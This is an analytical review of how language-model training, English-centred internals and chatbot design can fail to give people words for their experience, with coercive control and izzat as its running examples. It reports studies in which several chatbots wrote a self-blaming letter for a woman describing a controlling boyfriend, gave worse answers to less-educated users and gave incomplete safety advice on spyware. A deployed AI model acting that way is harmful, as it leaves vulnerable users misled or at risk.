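Mockaitytė presents the slur case as a possibility but did not test it on a model. The audits of pretraining filters make it plausible, since many of the filters were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. But those filters act on training documents, and some use word lists. A reward model scores the whole answer and could learn that a word is an insult in one conversation and a self-description in another, if its training comparisons include both uses.

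### ADHD and human feedback

Mockaitytė's thesis is a literature review that focuses mainly on adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She examines what AI companies have published about RLHF and asks whether each stage represents different people, accommodates different ways of communicating, and preserves people's own voices.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers, to rate answers for InstructGPT, an early tuned model. Anthropic's early work used about 20 raters, all in the United States. Later, ChatGPT's users in 193 countries could give feedback, but usually only by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two answers. Mockaitytė points out that someone who must choose between two answers that both misdescribe ADHD cannot reject both.

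InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. One advantage of this older format over pairs was that raters were more likely to see a rare term. If each answer has a 2.1% chance of containing the term, it will appear in about 4% of pairs, 8% of sets of four and 17% of sets of nine.

Her argument about style is weaker. She cites a finding that adults with ADHD use more words than others to tell the same story, and infers that training on a majority's preference for brevity would exclude them. But people who write at length may not want to read long answers. She also cites evidence that adults with ADHD lose concentration faster, which suggests that many would benefit from short answers. The thesis identifies places where RLHF could fail this group, but showing that it does would require ratings from people with and without ADHD, and a comparison of models trained on each group's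 ratings.

### Tuning that favours a minority concept

The formula favours dominant concepts only through the starting probabilities and the rewards, and developers can change the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs* (2025), González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that more pluralism in human feedback would make models both more knowledgeable and fairer. How much this helps a rare concept depends on how developers use the ratings. In the example with 100 raters, increasing the number who have lived with a controlling partner from 20 to 40 raises the probability of "coercive control" from 0.13% to 0.9%, which is still below its starting probability because these raters remain a minority in a pooled vote. If developers instead used only these raters' choices for messages about controlling partners, and 95% of those choices favoured the term, its probability would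 rise to 88%.

Developers can also write principles for a model to use when it criticises answers, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which the company combined with human feedback for Claude 2. If a principle about pointing out patterns of domination gave answers that did so a two-point advantage, the rare term would rise to 54% with β = 0.5. This avoids the majority vote, but somebody has to know the concept before they can write the principle. Replacing human raters with a model is not enough by itself. Four of the five preference-tuned models that Murthy and colleagues tested had learned from AI-generated preferences, and tuned models in their study were generally less diverse.

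Some experimental evidence supports changing how tuning uses the ratings. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one designed to make a model's probabilities match the reward model's preferences. On their own measure of mismatch, the error fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In the example, if the method worked perfectly, a one-point lead for "coercive control" would make that term appear in 73% of answers. But because the method copies the reward model's preferences, it would also copy a majority's preference for "jealous".

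Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model to detect disagreement among raters. It gives each answer a range of scores, which should be wide when hidden differences between raters affect their judgments. They tested it on comparisons that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which standard each rater had used. The model could explain 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data from the answers alone, and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer could use this method to find out whether raters disagree about naming coercive control, and then ask which raters disagree and why.

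Other researchers reward variety directly. *PRISM* (2026) lists recent methods that add reward for rare outcomes or for answers that differ in meaning. It also notes that in reasoning and programming, adding more varied examples does not help if training still concentrates on one kind of solution. Rewarding rarity might bring back the term "coercive control", but it would equally reward a rare and mistaken diagnosis of the husband, so someone still has to judge whether the answer is right.

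Users can recover some of the lost variety without new training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers along with their probabilities. They report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that just asking for all the answers works about as well or better. In one test, GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, and its coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

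Both results suggest that a tuned model can still produce many less likely answers. The woman with the controlling husband could therefore ask for several different explanations of his behaviour, even without knowing the term she needs. But she would have to suspect that the first explanation was incomplete, and then judge which of the others fitted her marriage.

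## English inside multilingual models, and moral concepts from other languages

Suppose the woman with the controlling husband writes to a chatbot in Urdu. A model trained mostly on English may fail to apply what it learned about coercive control to her message, and it may also misread her moral vocabulary. She might write that her husband forbids visits to her sister because they would damage the family's *izzat*. The word, used in Urdu and several other South Asian languages, means honour, respect or standing, often that of a whole family. A model that takes *izzat* to mean a man's personal pride will misunderstand what she could lose by disobeying him.

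### How much text each language has

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much of it reaches a training corpus. In *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024) compare the number of speakers with the number of Wikipedia articles, which they use as a rough measure of a language's digital text. In early 2023, Breton had about 200,000 speakers and 78,361 articles, while Swahili had about 80 million speakers and 76,417 articles. That is about 390 articles per thousand Breton speakers and fewer than one per thousand Swahili speakers. Minority languages in rich countries get much more economic and cultural support than indigenous minority languages elsewhere. But large languages such as Swahili have official status and academic support, so a lack of official backing alone does not explain the difference.

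*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* extends the comparison to 7,613 languages. It scores each language's strength offline, based on its number of first-language speakers and whether families and institutions keep it in use, and its presence in web pages, Wikipedia, datasets, models and archives. About 2,000 languages, 27% of the total, are above the median offline and below it online. The paper calls these "Invisible Giants" and describes them as having millions of speakers, but the method does not require that, since half of all languages are above the median however small they are. Comparisons between individual languages are easier to interpret. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little text on the sites that matter for training, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence.

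### The logit lens

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it represents the token by a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds to these numbers without changing the length of the list. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state *h* into probabilities for the next token. It has a fixed list of numbers *u*ₜ for every token *t* in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, called a logit. The probability of *t* is then:

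P(*t*) = exp(*u*ₜ · *h*) / Σ exp(*u*ₛ · *h*)

The sum runs over every token *s* in the vocabulary. Because the hidden state has the same length in every layer, researchers can apply this formula to a middle layer and see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in 2020.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the lens to three sizes of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese only 0.13%, although that was still 2.6 billion tokens. The models had to translate a word, repeat a word, or fill in a missing word in a sentence. In the translation task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as *fleur*. The lens often showed the English word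 "flower" in the middle layers, even though neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English.

The table shows results for the largest model, which has 80 layers, when it translated into Chinese. Uncertainty is in bits. A choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit of uncertainty, and a blind guess among all 32,000 tokens would have about 15.

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Language that the lens shows |
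|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | Mostly English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

The smaller models behaved similarly, and so did the large one with French, German and Russian. English was less prominent in the repetition task, and in Chinese the probability of the correct word rose alongside that of its English equivalent. Wendler and colleagues suspect the Chinese result arose because every Chinese word they chose was a single token, while most of the Russian words were split into several. If so, the models' processing depends more on English for languages with few tokens of their own.

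*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined whole sentences instead of single words. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. No English word appeared first for small grammatical words such as *du* and *le*. The researchers also had four models each generate 720 sentences, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Of the four models, Aya was trained for the most languages (23), and Gemma was trained only for English.

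### English, or a neutral space close to English?

These results have two possible explanations. The middle layers may represent English words, so that the model in effect translates a French message into English and its answer back into French. Or they may represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closest to English words. The logit lens cannot distinguish between these explanations because it can only describe a hidden state in terms of tokens.

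An invented example shows why. Suppose a hidden state has a value of 10 for the concept of a flower and 0 for language, so it contains no information about language. The token "flower" has a value of 1 for the concept and −1 for language, while the Chinese token has 0.7 and 1. The English token then scores 10 and the Chinese token 7, so the lens makes the English word exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the Chinese one. The English word scores higher only because its token matches the concept more strongly, perhaps because it appeared more often in training.

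Wendler and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind. They measured how much of each hidden state pointed in directions that affect the choice of token. On a scale where a typical token scores 100%, the states scored only about 20% until layer 70, so most of their content was something other than an English word. They conclude that the model works with concepts, but that these are biased towards English.

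Schut and colleagues argue that the middle layers are centred on English. Their best evidence comes from steering, in which researchers change a model's hidden states while it writes. For example, they subtract the state for "hate" from the state for "love" and add a multiple of the difference to make the output more about love. Steering counted as successful if the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Differences calculated from English text generally worked best, even compared with those calculated from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the middle layers were language-neutral, differences from every language would work about equally well.

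That does not follow if the model has learned concepts better from English. A difference calculated from English text might then be a cleaner measurement of a concept that all the languages share. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that meaning and language are partly separable. It blended the hidden states for one fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch. The model answered correctly about as often as before, and only the language of the answer changed, with a bias towards English.

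In 2025 Anthropic reported evidence that Claude shares some concepts across languages. Its researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced the model's features, internal units that each respond to something recognisable. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. They activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of these mechanisms between languages than a smaller model did. "Small" is an easy case, though, because English, French and Chinese all have a common word for it.

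The most direct way to test the effect of English is to change how much of it a model learns from. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each feature, they counted how often it was active in each language and calculated the entropy of the result:

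*H* = −Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ

Here *p*ₗ is language *l*'s share of the feature's activity. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five scores log 5, or about 1.61. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers had the most widely shared features, whatever the proportion of English, and the researchers found no systematic lean towards English. Switching off one language's features in the last layers and switching on another's moved the output towards the second language.

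This is good evidence that a shared space can form in a model's middle layers without English dominance. But the 12-layer models had about 178 million parameters, compared with 70 billion in the largest Llama-2, and even smaller four-layer models did not show the pattern. A large model trained mostly on English could develop a bias toward English that these small models lack. Together, the experiments fit best with a shared space that is closer to English in some models than in others, which would also explain why Aya used English less than Gemma did.

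Pairs of words that English merges into one would provide a sharper test. French has *cousin* and *cousine* for male and female cousins, and Italian has *cugino* and *cugina*. Bella and colleagues show a machine translation system turning a French sentence about a female cousin into an Italian one about a male cousin. Such systems often translate from French to Italian through English, where "cousin" doesn't specify sex. If a language model's middle layers held only English words, they would lose this information too. A correct translation would not show that the middle layers had kept it, because later layers can attend to the French word. Researchers would have to copy the middle hidden state into a prompt that contained no French and see whether the model still produced *cugina*.

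### Concepts with no English equivalent

A concept can be independent of any one language and still make the same distinctions as English. Suppose a model has a single feature for brothers that is active in English, Hungarian and Korean text. The feature would score high on Harrasse and colleagues' measure, but it would not distinguish older from younger brothers, a difference that matters in everyday Korean and Hungarian.

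The logit lens experiments also leave out the most relevant words. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations. *Xiào*, the respect and care that children owe their parents, would not have qualified because its usual translation, "filial piety", is more than one token. Schut and colleagues looked for the English equivalent of each word a model produced, so they could not detect whether English concepts shaped the model's use of a word with no equivalent. For *izzat*, the lens might show "honour", but that would not reveal whether the model understood *izzat* or had replaced it with honour.

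Harrasse and colleagues report one hint that a model can preserve connections that English lacks. In the model with 20% English, features linked the Arabic *qalb*, "heart", to an older sense of change or transformation. They take this as a sign that the model had recovered the word's history. Spelling may be a simpler explanation, because the Arabic words for "heart" and "turning over" have the same letters.

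Most of the measurements concern kinship and food. Bella and colleagues discuss the English sentence "My brother is three years younger than me", which leading translation systems rendered in Hungarian, Korean, Japanese and Mongolian as "My elder brother is three years younger than me". These languages have no general word for a brother, or only a rare one, so the systems used a common word that means "elder brother". Swahili has no word for rice in general, and "This rice is tasty" was translated as "This raw rice is tasty". The systems have since added correct translations, but only as second or third suggestions.

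The researchers also use results from 50 English sentences with kinship terms that Google Translate had translated into five languages. For each term, they measured how far the translation's meaning was from the correct one in a hierarchy of concepts, where "elder brother" is a narrower concept than "brother". The average distance was 0.34 for Russian, 0.38 for Japanese, 0.90 for Korean, 1.06 for Hungarian and 1.12 for Mongolian. Some errors are unavoidable, since nobody can translate "My brother is kind" into Korean without guessing whether he is older or younger than the speaker. But the sentence about the younger brother contains all the information a translator needs.

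Kinship terms can affect moral judgments, although they are not moral terms themselves. In parts of South India, using the right one of 16 words for a cousin shows respect, and in many families birth order determines who should support ageing parents. A model that mixes up which brother is older could give bad advice about a dispute over that support, even if it interprets every moral word correctly. Mollema's four questions about the Akan concepts came closer to testing moral ideas.

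A proper test of *izzat* could follow the same steps as the test for coercive control. The model would define the word, pick it from a list, use it for a plain description and give advice that depended on it. The test would be most informative in cases where *izzat* and honour differ. For example, neighbours might gossip about a woman who has done nothing wrong, so that her honour is intact but her family's *izzat* suffers. A model that treats the two words as interchangeable would probably predict that the family has nothing to worry about.

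Such a test should include judgment as well as translation. A model could translate *izzat* well and still ignore it when deciding whether the woman should visit her sister. Wendler and colleagues suggest borrowing experiments from psychologists who study language, since the same concept can have different emotional associations in different languages. A tester could describe one family's situation in Urdu and English and ask the model how serious the loss of *izzat*, or standing, was. Bilingual people would have to judge both versions too, because their answers might also differ between the two languages.

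### Language modelling bias as an epistemic injustice

Bella and colleagues use the term "language modelling bias" for technology that represents or processes some languages less well than others because of its design. They measure it by dividing the standard deviation of performance across languages by the average:

*b* = σ / μ

The kinship translations have an average distance of 0.76 and a standard deviation of about 0.37, which gives a bias of 0.49. A system that performed equally in every language would score zero, whether it performed well or badly. If Google halved every error, the score would still be 0.49. The measure captures only how unequal the results are, so it has to be read together with their quality.

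Their clearest example of bias by design is Open Multilingual Wordnet, a dictionary database that links words in different languages through concepts. Its first version allowed only concepts that have an English word. The researchers tested it on 32 concepts from areas where languages differ. Its structure could represent 68% of the correct links for English but only 49 to 51% for the Asian languages, and more data could not have raised these figures. IndoWordNet, which links languages through Hindi, favoured Indian languages instead. A later version of Open Multilingual Wordnet, whose concepts do not depend on any one language, covered 86 to 92%.

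The comparison helps separate faults in language models that more data could correct from faults that require a new design. A language model learns its middle layers from text, unlike the database's fixed list of English concepts, so more Urdu text could in principle change how a model represents *izzat*. But how a model splits words into tokens is a design choice. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models' first layers, up to the third, reassembled Arabic words from fragments, even with a tokenizer built from equal amounts of text in all five languages. They think this partly explains the weaker results in Arabic.

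Bella and colleagues blame research habits as well as technology. They cite a count of papers from the main computational linguistics conference between 2013 and 2021, in which 83% were about English, explicitly or by default. Engineers who do not know a language may also damage its text without noticing. For instance, they may strip accents when preparing the text, which does little harm in English but removes differences of meaning in other languages. The people who could point out such mistakes often have no part in the work, or only a minor one as annotators or checkers.

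According to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, some of the same researchers have argued that language modelling bias is a form of epistemic injustice because the technology is precise for dominant groups and poor at representing ideas that matter to others. The exclusion of speakers from research resembles Fricker's hermeneutical marginalisation. Her definition of hermeneutical injustice also requires that someone fail to make a significant experience understood, a condition that a mistake about rice would rarely meet but an asylum case could meet more easily. If an applicant's claim depends on a family obligation that a translation system cannot express, an official may reject her without learning what she meant. A human interpreter also lacks a word for the obligation but can ask her to explain it, and a chatbot could do this too if its developers trained it to.

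A multilingual model with shared concepts might learn about evolution from English text and explain it in isiZulu with a description or a borrowed word. This makes one example in *Invisible Languages* seem less convincing. The paper argues that a model cannot properly support scientific discussion in isiZulu if text in the language lacks terms for dinosaurs or evolution, which would be true of a model trained on isiZulu alone. A multilingual model might also recognise coercive control in the Urdu message even if few Urdu writers had ever named it. The shared space that threatens *izzat* could therefore help to fill a gap in Urdu. One could test this by translating a plain description of the husband into several languages and comparing how often a model identifies coercive control in each.

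### Does it help to use the local language?

English often works better for ordinary tasks. Wendler and colleagues cite several studies in which models did better on questions in other languages after translating them into English or reasoning in English. That approach is risky for a message about *izzat*, because the translation may replace the word before the model has analyzed it. But writing in Urdu does not guarantee that the model will use Urdu concepts either. Schut and colleagues warn that users cannot see a model's reliance on English, since the answer may be in fluent Urdu.

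*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* reports better results for English prompts than for local-language ones, but only the English prompts named the culture, so the comparison does not show whether English itself helped. A woman writing in Urdu might therefore gain more by mentioning where she lives than by switching to English. She could also leave *izzat* untranslated and explain what it means in her family.

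Training a model specifically for a language may also help, as Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, found for Bengali, which has more than 260 million speakers. They trained two small models, the multilingual mBERT and the Bengali BanglaBERT, each on 19 datasets, to judge whether a text was positive or negative. They then compared scores for similar sentences that signalled different identities through cues such as names, kinship terms and the choice between *jol* and *pani*, two Bengali words for water.

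| Identity | Models with significantly higher scores for one group | Models with significantly higher scores for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 61% for men | 24% for women |
| Religion | 61% for Muslims | 24% for Hindus |
| Nationality | 50% for Bangladeshis | 26% for Indians |

The models based on BanglaBERT were generally less biased than those based on mBERT, but no dataset was free of bias, and a dataset that did well on one kind of identity often did badly on another. Most of the datasets' developers were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi. The researchers found no significant link between developers' backgrounds and the direction of bias, but with only 19 datasets they could easily have missed a modest link.

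The study measures positive and negative tone in models much simpler than a chatbot, so it cannot show how a current model would judge a Bengali family's dispute. It does show that text in a community's own language can favour some of its members over others. This complicates the case of *izzat*, because if Urdu writers mostly describe a husband's rules as protecting the family's *izzat*, that concept may displace coercive control in Urdu, as jealousy does in English. The woman needs a model whose responses take into account why her family's standing matters to her and also point out that her husband is using it to control her.

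## Chatbots that help people name what happened to them

The American sociologist Evan Stark gave the best-known account of coercive control in his book *Coercive Control* (2007). Earlier researchers had counted violent incidents. According to Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch's *Same violence, different answer* (2026), Stark instead saw partner abuse as a sustained pattern of domination that narrows a person's freedom of action.

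Counting incidents misses most of such a pattern. If a man hit his wife once four years ago and has checked her phone every evening since, the count includes only the old assault. *Coercive Control and Intimate Partner Violence* takes a similar example from a review by Hamberger and colleagues, in which a man systematically beat his wife while telling her never to go against his will. Years after the violence stopped, she might still react with fear to any sign of his disapproval. Stark calls her position a "condition of unfreedom".

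Control and violence often occur together. *Predictors of spousal coercive control and its association with intimate partner violence* used a 2015–16 national survey of India to estimate that 13% of women who reported no controlling acts had suffered physical violence in the past year, against 53% of women who reported six such acts. The survey cannot show which came first, but the association is a reason to ask a woman who complains only about her husband's rules whether he has also hurt her.

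Some violent couples do not fit Stark's description. In *Is It Safe Enough?*, couple therapists distinguish coercive controlling violence from situational couple violence, in which an argument escalates and one or both partners lash out in anger. One therapist mostly saw partners separately if there was too much fear or imbalance between them. Advice to talk things over may help a couple who fight about money, but it could endanger a woman whose husband punishes disagreement.

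Coercive control entered criminal law in England and Wales through the Serious Crime Act 2015. Section 76 makes it an offence to behave repeatedly or continuously in a controlling or coercive way towards a partner or family member, if this has a serious effect on the victim and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. The effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or if alarm or distress substantially disrupts her daily life. Scotland and Ireland passed their own laws in 2018. In Australia, coercive control became an offence in New South Wales in July 2024 and in Queensland in May 2025. Police officers in these places have a category for coercive control, though they may still fail to use it, whereas the official who interviewed Carmita Wood had no category for harassment.

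*Understanding Intimate Partner Violence* (Tolmie, Smith and Wilson, 2023) considers the concept of coercive control an improvement on earlier views, but warns that the concept can harm victims unless it forms part of a wider account of how society and its institutions trap them. A woman may stay because she has no money of her own, or because the police ignored her last call. If a chatbot explains only her husband's behaviour, it leaves out these obstacles.

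### Describing a partner in his own terms

A woman who has never heard of coercive control may now tell a chatbot about her marriage. To help her understand it, the model has to infer a pattern from the events and offer a name for it. She then has to decide whether the name fits, and she may want to use it when talking to a friend, a helpline or the police. Any of these steps can fail, including her initial description.

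An abused woman's husband may have influenced what she writes to a chatbot. *Toward an Agential Conception of Hermeneutical Injustice* (2023), whose author has worked with survivors of domestic violence, argues that abusers can isolate their victims from the concepts they need to recognise the abuse. In these cases one person deliberately keeps another from understanding her situation, whereas Fricker holds that hermeneutical injustice is always structural. An isolated woman may describe her husband's rules as signs of love, leave out the ones she has got used to, and ask the chatbot how to stop upsetting him.

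Chang and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to a message of this kind. In their script, a woman writes that her boyfriend loves her and wants to see her location, and that he got upset when she asked for some space. She has decided that she was wrong and wants help writing a letter that says it is all her fault. In late June 2026, the researchers sent versions of this message to seven chatbots in nine languages, varying the boyfriend's motives and level of distress. They ran each combination seven times and collected 3,528 replies. Two language models scored the replies, and trained native speakers independently coded about 15% of them.

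In every language, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter. They also nearly always named the control, challenged the woman's self-blame and affirmed her right to decide. The table shows some of the results for the other five models: Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The last three columns give the share of replies that called the situation control or coercion when the woman mentioned only his love, when she added that he wanted to protect her, and when she added that an ex had cheated on him.

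| Language | Declined the letter | Named control: love only | Protection | Past betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| English | 70% | 64% | 61% | 54% |
| Catalan | 61% | 79% | 84% | 79% |
| Russian | 55% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Arabic | 50% | 60% | 73% | 50% |
| Hindi | 36% | 53% | 83% | 40% |
| Chinese | 20% | 60% | 70% | 63% |

A model can name the control and still help the woman submit to it. The five models named the control far more often in Russian than in Hebrew, but in Russian they less often declined to write the letter. Qwen is the clearest case. It declined in 96% of English replies and 25% of Chinese ones, although it still named the control in Chinese. DeepSeek declined in 84% of English replies and 2% of Chinese ones, but it also named the control less often in Chinese.

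Lack of text is an unlikely explanation, since Chinese is among the languages with the most training data. Results were also better in Catalan than in Spanish, which has far more text. Chang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Qwen may have done less safety tuning in Chinese than American companies do in English. They could not test this, but it would fit a model that has learned the concept and does not act on it.

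The boyfriend's excuse mattered most in Hindi. The models named the control in 37 of 70 replies when the woman mentioned only love, in 58 when she wrote that he wanted to keep her safe, and in 28 when she mentioned the ex who had cheated. Chang and colleagues conjecture that models name the control more often when the excuse is protection because feminists have long criticised that excuse, and less often when it is the ex's cheating because that draws attention to his suffering. Each set of 70 replies came from only two messages and five models, so the exact figures may not hold for other wordings.

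The study includes no harmless cases, such as a couple who share their locations because one of them cycles home at night, so it cannot show whether the models would label all location sharing as control. The woman also reports only one demand, whereas Stark described a sustained pattern, so a model might reasonably answer only that the demand could be part of something worse.

Models may also answer differently depending on who the user seems to be. Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT reported in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) that models gave worse answers to users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English. This resembles what Kay and colleagues call access injustice, because the information a person gets depends on her identity. A migrant wife who mentions her schooling or apologises for her English would give a model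 the same kind of cue, though the MIT study did not concern partner abuse.

### Judging real accounts of relationships

In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts that people had written for their own purposes on a Reddit forum for relationship advice. Each post had a clear victim and perpetrator, and the researchers rewrote it with every combination of genders. Four models then answered a questionnaire about each version. One item asked whether the post described intimate partner violence, which the researchers define to include psychological and economic harm. The table gives the share of posts for which each model answered yes. The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT the researchers tested.

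| Model | Woman harmed by a man | Man harmed by a woman | Woman harmed by a woman | Man harmed by a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 17.1% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 40.1% | 36.3% |

Prama and colleagues emphasise that all four models recognised abuse less often when a woman abused a man than when a man abused a woman. The gap was about 4 points for GPT and 3 for Grok, but less than 1 for Gemini and Llama. The choice of model mattered much more. If a man described an abusive girlfriend, Llama would have been about two and a half times as likely as GPT to recognise the abuse.

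No expert judged the posts, so nobody can tell which model was closest to the truth. Gemini's figures for two women and two men are identical in all ten categories the researchers measured, which suggests an error in the data. Since the questionnaire named the categories, the study does not test whether the models would use them unprompted.

The bias against recognising male victims could come from the concept as well as from the models. *Perceptions of Psychological Intimate Partner Violence* describes the Power and Control Wheel, a diagram that counsellors and advocates commonly use to teach about abuse. Its first version defined women as victims and men as abusers, and a later version challenged this and added tactics specific to LGBT couples. Stark's subtitle is *How Men Entrap Women in Personal Life*. A model that learned about coercive control mainly from such material would also have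 learned to expect male abusers and female victims. But it isn't obvious that models should recognise male and female victims at equal rates, because the same threat can be more frightening from a stronger partner.

### Accepting, rejecting or adapting a name

If a model offers a name, the woman still has to decide whether it describes her marriage. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Prama and colleagues studied users, so their work cannot show what she would do with the answer. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, the study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, is more informative about this step. Its aim is "hermeneutical autonomy", people's ability to use the resources they need to describe their own experience.

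The researchers first interviewed ten people. One woman had noticed feelings for female classmates in elementary school but had no words for them until she found lesbian communities online, where people asked each other which type of lesbian they were. An asexual participant said supportive comments were almost impossible to find outside their community, and explaining asexuality to hostile strangers was like giving free lessons to people who did not care.

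The team built Queerbot on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash after workshops with eight participants, two of whom had also been interviewees. Before it answers, the system searches a library of theory, books, films and community writing, to which participants contributed. One mode offers comfort and similar experiences, another discusses a difficult post, a third drafts replies to hostile posts, and a fourth asks users questions about themselves. Users can see what Queerbot has recorded about them and correct or delete any item, such as a label they tried out and no longer want the system to use.

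Eleven other people then tried Queerbot, the Taiwanese prototype. One described an unpleasant encounter without using the word "misogyny". Queerbot introduced the word, and the participant welcomed it as a topic to explore. Others found labels useful in society but too narrow to describe a whole identity, and preferred Queerbot's longer descriptions. A chatbot could similarly offer the woman with the controlling husband the term "coercive control" along with a plain account of the pattern, so that she could accept the account even if she rejected the term.

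The evidence is encouraging but limited. The participants were 19 to 31 years old, found the study through community networks, and used Queerbot in one session of about 90 minutes with two of its designers present. No participants tried an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Many participants also described themselves with terms such as "demisexual" or "androsexual", so they already had more vocabulary than someone who doesn't know what to call her experience.

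A name can also replace a description that suited the speaker better. In a second Delft bachelor thesis, which shares its main title with Mockaitytė's review of human feedback and ADHD, Miia Zhang (2025) compares stories by GPT-4o with Reddit posts by people with ADHD. Zhang's prompts imitated the community's way of writing and used six invented personas, and each prompt was submitted three times. Zhang reports four recurring faults in the model's stories: treating the speaker as an object of analysis, forcing the experience into an authorised definition, giving no weight to what the speaker says, and replacing the speaker's own style with clinical vocabulary.

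Zhang also looked for a lack of names, but it is not among the four. This is plausible for ADHD, which has a large medical literature, and it suggests that an official concept can crowd out a person's own account even when the concept is correct. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) similarly criticises researchers, who may apply their own vocabulary to communities that already have terms for their experience. But Zhang's thesis is weak evidence of how often this happens. Zhang chose Reddit posts for their narrative depth but kept every reply from the model, which favoured the human writers. The categories also came from theories of epistemic injustice, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

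The stakes are higher in psychotherapy. De Proost and Pozzi warn in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice* (2023) that conversational AI could wrong patients as knowers. When a patient tells a therapist that an interpretation doesn't fit, the therapist has a reason to reconsider it. A chatbot may drop the interpretation just because she objected, or repeat it in softer words. Neither response helps her find out whether she was right to object.

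### Using the name to get help

Even if the woman accepts that her husband is controlling her, she may still need to explain it to others. A friend may never have heard of coercive control, and a police officer may want to know what her husband did on particular days. The name alone would not be enough under the 2015 Act, because she would have to describe repeated behaviour and its effect on her. A chatbot could help her put events in order, but if it rewrote her account in the language of the statute, an officer might wonder which words were hers.

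Some services have built chatbots for people in her position. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that Anne Wintemute co-founded Aimee Says, whose chatbot Aimee helps survivors recognise abuse and decide what to do next. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States offers another, Ruth, alongside its telephone, online chat and text services, according to *The Use of AI Chatbots in Domestic Violence and Sexual Assault Contexts* (2026). Survivors also use general chatbots for emotional support and legal advice.

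Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, compared Ruth and Aimee with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They collected questions about abuse through phones, shared accounts, trackers and similar technology, and had experts assess the answers to a sample of these questions. The experts judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% lacked an important safety warning, even though the prompts told the models to put survivors' safety first. In eight answers about spyware on a phone, GPT-4o recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet traffic from outsiders but does not remove spyware.

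These figures do not show how often the models would fail with typical questions, because the test questions covered 17 types of abuse and 28 technical means, including rare ones. The general models date from August 2024 and February 2025, so newer ones may do better. The questions also mostly came from people who knew or suspected that a partner was using technology against them, so they test the help people get after they have recognised the problem.

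The team also surveyed 114 survivors about the answers. Some called them "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and some worried that the advice ignored the chance that the abuser would retaliate. For example, if a woman removes a tracking app, her husband will notice that it has stopped working. Naming the abuse carries a similar risk if the chatbot does not warn her that he may retaliate when she confronts him with the word.

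Lombard, Butterby and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, examined survivors' views of such a tool, including their apprehensions. Neither they nor Prakash and colleagues followed women to see whether helplines or police were more willing to help once a chatbot had named what happened to them.

### A private source of words

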